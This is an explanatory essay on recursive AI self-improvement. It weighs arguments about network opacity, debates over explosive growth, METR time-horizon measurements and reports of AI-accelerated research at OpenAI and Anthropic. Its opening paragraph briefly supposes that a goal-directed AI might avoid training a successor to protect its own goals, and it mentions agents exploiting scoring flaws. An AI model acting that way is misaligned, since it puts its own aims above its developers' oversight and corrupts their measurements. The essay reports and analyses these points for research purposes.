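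Those who accept the argument usually also point to practical obstacles. Training a network takes far more computing power than running it, needs a great deal of data and can fail. A system with goals of its own might also avoid training a successor, since it could not check that the successor shared those goals. Some people concluded that going from human level to far beyond it would take years or decades, which would give competitors time to catch up and governments time to respond.

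### Many pieces or a few deep insights

How much a system could gain by redesigning itself also depends on where ability comes from. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in 2008. Hanson expected powerful AI to come from many separate pieces of knowledge, tools and small techniques, which different organisations would develop and trade. No single improvement would then put one system far ahead. Yudkowsky expected most of the difference to come from a few deep insights into how minds work. He often cited the human brain, which is built much like a chimpanzee's but can do far more. Hanson attributed more of that difference to culture, which lets people accumulate what others have learned.

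Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the subject in 2017, when the program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Within three days it was stronger than the version that had beaten a world champion. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence that one simple method could replace a lot of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that Go is just one narrow game and that general ability might still require many parts.

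Research on trained networks gives some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Nikankin and colleagues found hundreds of overlapping rules behind a language model's arithmetic, and the quantization model describes a network's knowledge as a very long list of skills. Both resemble Hanson's view. But the training program that produces these rules and skills is short, and one improvement to it can strengthen thousands of skills at once, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. A system might find such an improvement without understanding any of the individual rules or skills.

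### Doubts about explosive growth

Another objection applies whether or not anyone can read the network. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants that AI may reach human-level intelligence but doubts that it would then improve fast enough, for long enough, to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Some advocates expect extreme growth. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

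Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace took about eighteen times as much research effort at the end of that period as at the start. Thorstad attributes this to the problem rather than the researchers, so replacing people with machines would not remove the difficulty. Bottlenecks are another reason. If nine tenths of a process can be made arbitrarily fast and the rest cannot change, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.

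He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains. But whether the gains look linear depends partly on the scale. A gain of 400 points in a chess rating multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds.

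These reasons are strongest against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude. Thorstad accepts that research may still go modestly beyond current knowledge despite diminishing returns, and most of the argument is consistent with a few years of very fast progress.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) predicted that AI would improve itself through a distributed collection of specialised AI services, rather than through one opaque agent that rewrites its own mind. These services would speed up AI development because the tasks that people automate include those of AI research. Each would contribute to the next generation of products, much as engineers do, and none would have to modify itself.

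### Improving a network without reading it

Drexler's picture leads to the main reply to the argument from opacity, that developers already improve networks they cannot read. They change the training data, training code, architecture or amount of computing power, then train a small model and measure the result. If the result is better, they try the change on a larger model. When Liu and colleagues replaced 7,000 bins with ordinary coordinates and added noise, their network predicted orbits better, and they could have found this by testing alone. Farmers improved wheat in a similar way for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

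Compared with a seed AI, a network's weights resemble compiled code, and its training program resembles the source code. The training program is short and readable, and an AI system that can write software can edit it. The first step of the argument is therefore too strong. To improve a network, a system has to measure the effect of a change, but it doesn't need to know why the change has that effect.

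Opacity still makes improvement harder. Without understanding the mechanism, developers have to try out each idea, and trials on large models are expensive. Trials on small models are cheaper, but their results may not hold for large ones. A change can also raise a test score while having some other effect that the test doesn't measure and nobody looked for, as when R1-Zero began to mix languages.

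Direct editing has achieved much less. Du, Tang and colleagues amplified features in a small model, which improved the format of its answers far more than the arithmetic.

AI might also remove the opacity. Drexler's report says that deep-learning methods may remain opaque, but also that deep learning can help to interpret what networks represent. AI agents already write descriptions of neurons that predict some of their behaviour. A person at Anthropic needed a few hours to trace the circuits behind a short prompt, and thousands of agents could work on such tasks at once. If they succeeded, the second and third steps of the argument would weaken, and the kind of redesign Yudkowsky imagined might become possible.

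Speed is only part of the problem. Labels for neurons did not settle how Llama 3 8B adds, and more labels of the same kind would not have helped. Someone also has to check the explanations. If AI systems produced accurate explanations of a network that were too long for people to follow, the systems could read the network but its developers still could not.

### How METR measures time horizons

How much AI systems can improve AI in the way that developers do depends on how much of the developers' work they can carry out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50 percent time horizon. An AI system's 50 percent time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the system has a 50 percent chance of completing.

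METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. (It uses the geometric mean, which limits the influence of very slow attempts.) An AI agent then tries each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. One way to write such a curve is

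chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply the chance falls. For an invented agent with h = 2 hours and b = 1, the chances are:

| Human time for the task | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

This agent's 50 percent horizon is two hours, and its 80 percent horizon is only half an hour.

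The best models of early 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. On new and harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have horizons of up to 27 hours. They usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, and they are getting better at tasks that are hard to score.

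A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are often several times faster. It does not mean that a model could replace an employee for three days. METR compares its agents with someone new to a project, such as a freelance contractor, and people who know a code base well would finish sooner. Most of its tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their scores drop substantially when people judge the overall quality of the work instead of running an automatic check.

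Even among suitable tasks, the chance of success varies a good deal. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who knows the horizon still cannot predict which group a new task will fall into.

### How firm the measurements are

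Long tasks are scarce, and measuring how long people take to do them is expensive. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, had human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. By May, METR's website warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The harder tasks in the November report were a response to this problem.

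Estimates of time horizons also depend on small decisions in the analysis. In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had raised the horizons of recent models by up to a quarter. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as one person usually differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A horizon measured at 27 hours could then be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

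The time-horizon scale may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard as those that take half an hour, but beyond that, difficulty rose steadily with length. Increasing task length from three minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in time horizons may have come from the range where longer tasks were barely harder.

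The hardest tasks to score may be the most informative for research on AI. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The first result is a problem for the reply to the argument from opacity, because anyone who improves networks without understanding them depends on good tests, and AI systems could not yet supply them in this experiment.

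### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on how its researchers use agents. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Fortune (2026) noted that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once.

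A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. It estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23 percent. The average hides large differences between kinds of work:

| Tasks handed to agents in October 2026 | Completed without help |
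|---|---|
| All tasks of two to four hours | 46% |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

The agents are also expensive. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

Agents can mostly monitor a training run, which is a large part of improving a network by trial and error. They do worst in the table at demanding software engineering, which has little to do with whether anyone can read the weights. So opacity does not seem to be the main obstacle to trial-and-error improvement.

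The figures are low compared with METR's. On the invented curve above, with b = 1, a 46 percent success rate on three-hour tasks corresponds to a horizon of about two and a half hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80 percent success. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times longer than the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one inside Google. Naam adds that the gap is growing and concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

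Naam is right that a METR time horizon should not be taken to describe work inside a company. OpenAI's tasks depend on context that METR deliberately leaves out, and often nobody has written down what counts as success. The comparison of growth rates is less secure. On the same curve, a rise in the success rate from 23 to 46 percent means the horizon grew 2.9-fold in seven months, compared with 3.8-fold at METR's rate. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents. OpenAI reported in September that agents were taking on more complex work, and if this continued into the autumn, the success rate understates how much they improved.

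### A twofold speed-up at Anthropic

Completing tasks is useful to a developer only if it speeds up overall progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether progress has sped up, using unusual access to the company's internal data. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Since October 2025, capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

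Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published measure combines scores on many benchmarks into an index. Mowshowitz acknowledges that one could argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument harder to defend.

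Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help researchers to produce a twofold speed-up. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence.) The calculation starts from

effective compute = compute multipliers × training compute

A compute multiplier is an improvement in methods that has the same effect as more computing power. If a new architecture reaches the same loss with half the compute, its multiplier is 2.

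Training compute and the multipliers are multiplied together, so their growth rates add. Suppose each normally provides half of the growth. If overall growth doubles from 1 to 2 and compute still provides 0.5, the multipliers have to provide 1.5, three times as much as before. If compute instead normally provides a third of the growth, the multipliers have to grow 2.5 times as fast as before.

Finding multipliers takes experiments as well as researchers. Cotra assumes that both inputs count equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to

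√(research labour × compute for experiments)

With the same compute, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times the labour, and perhaps ten times by now, because the easiest ideas are already gone. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

The estimate is sensitive to how much labour counts relative to compute. If labour counted for 70 percent instead of half, tripling the rate of discovery would take only 4.8 times the labour. The agreement with the staff's figure is also weak support, since people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. But the calculation does show why a large increase in research labour can produce a much smaller increase in progress. Compute limits the gain, as Thorstad's point about bottlenecks would suggest. The calculation also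 doesn't require a model to understand its own weights.

### Extrapolating a trend without its mechanism

Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's chart invites extrapolations of the same kind, and the result depends heavily on which part of it one extends. The table starts from a horizon of 27 hours and applies four doubling times that METR has published. Three of them come from its January update, which used an earlier set of tasks:

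| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|
| Models from 2019 onwards | 196 days | about 100 hours |
| Models from 2023 onwards | 131 days | about 190 hours |
| November 2026 report | about 110 days | about 270 hours |
| Models from 2024 onwards | 89 days | about 470 hours |

Each row assumes that whatever caused the growth will continue at the same rate. The network that continued planets' orbits by fitting ellipses relied on a similar assumption. Forecasts of a model's loss have a stronger basis, because developers know which inputs they are increasing and have measured the effect of each. Nobody has a comparable formula for time horizons. Their growth reflects larger models, better data, more reinforcement learning, better software around the models and, increasingly, the work of AI agents. Outsiders do not know how much each contributes.

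Some of these causes could run out. A developer that raises the share of its training compute spent on reinforcement learning from 1 percent to 50 percent has increased it fiftyfold, and cannot do so again without a much larger budget. A coming slowdown might not be visible in the early data. If horizons followed an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1,000 hours, growth at 27 hours would be only 2.7 percent slower than at the start, far too little to detect. METR does not fit such curves, because small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings. As a caution, Thorstad cites a 1960 model of the world's population that fitted the past well but implied that the population would become infinite in 2026.

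Other causes could strengthen, especially AI's contribution to research, and several recent forecasts have been too low. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. In January Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, somewhat more than the long-run trend implied. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5.3 to 66, and in March Cotra called the prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the prediction, although it is based on different and harder tasks.

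Older surveys of researchers pointed to much later dates. In one survey of leading AI researchers, published in 2016 and cited by Thorstad, the median respondent gave AI a 50 percent chance of reaching human-level intelligence by 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2070. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in the autumn of 2028.

The two dates refer to different milestones because METR's tasks mostly involve software, while human-level intelligence would also cover work in which success is hard to define. The survey is at least ten years old, so its respondents had not seen today's language models. But anyone who still expects the later dates must think the trend will slow or carry over poorly to other work. Without an explanation of what drives the trend, neither they nor the people who extrapolate it can show that the other side is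 wrong.

A small change in the rate of doubling would lead to very different outcomes. If every doubling takes 3.6 months, five take 18 months. If AI speeds up research so that each doubling takes only 80 percent as long as the one before, five take about 12 months, and on paper the horizon becomes infinite after 18 months. If ideas become harder to find and each doubling takes 25 percent longer than the one before, five take about 30 months. The first doubling takes the same time in all three cases, and the second takes 2.9, 3.6 or 4.5 months. With ranges as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, METR could not tell from a single new model which case was occurring.
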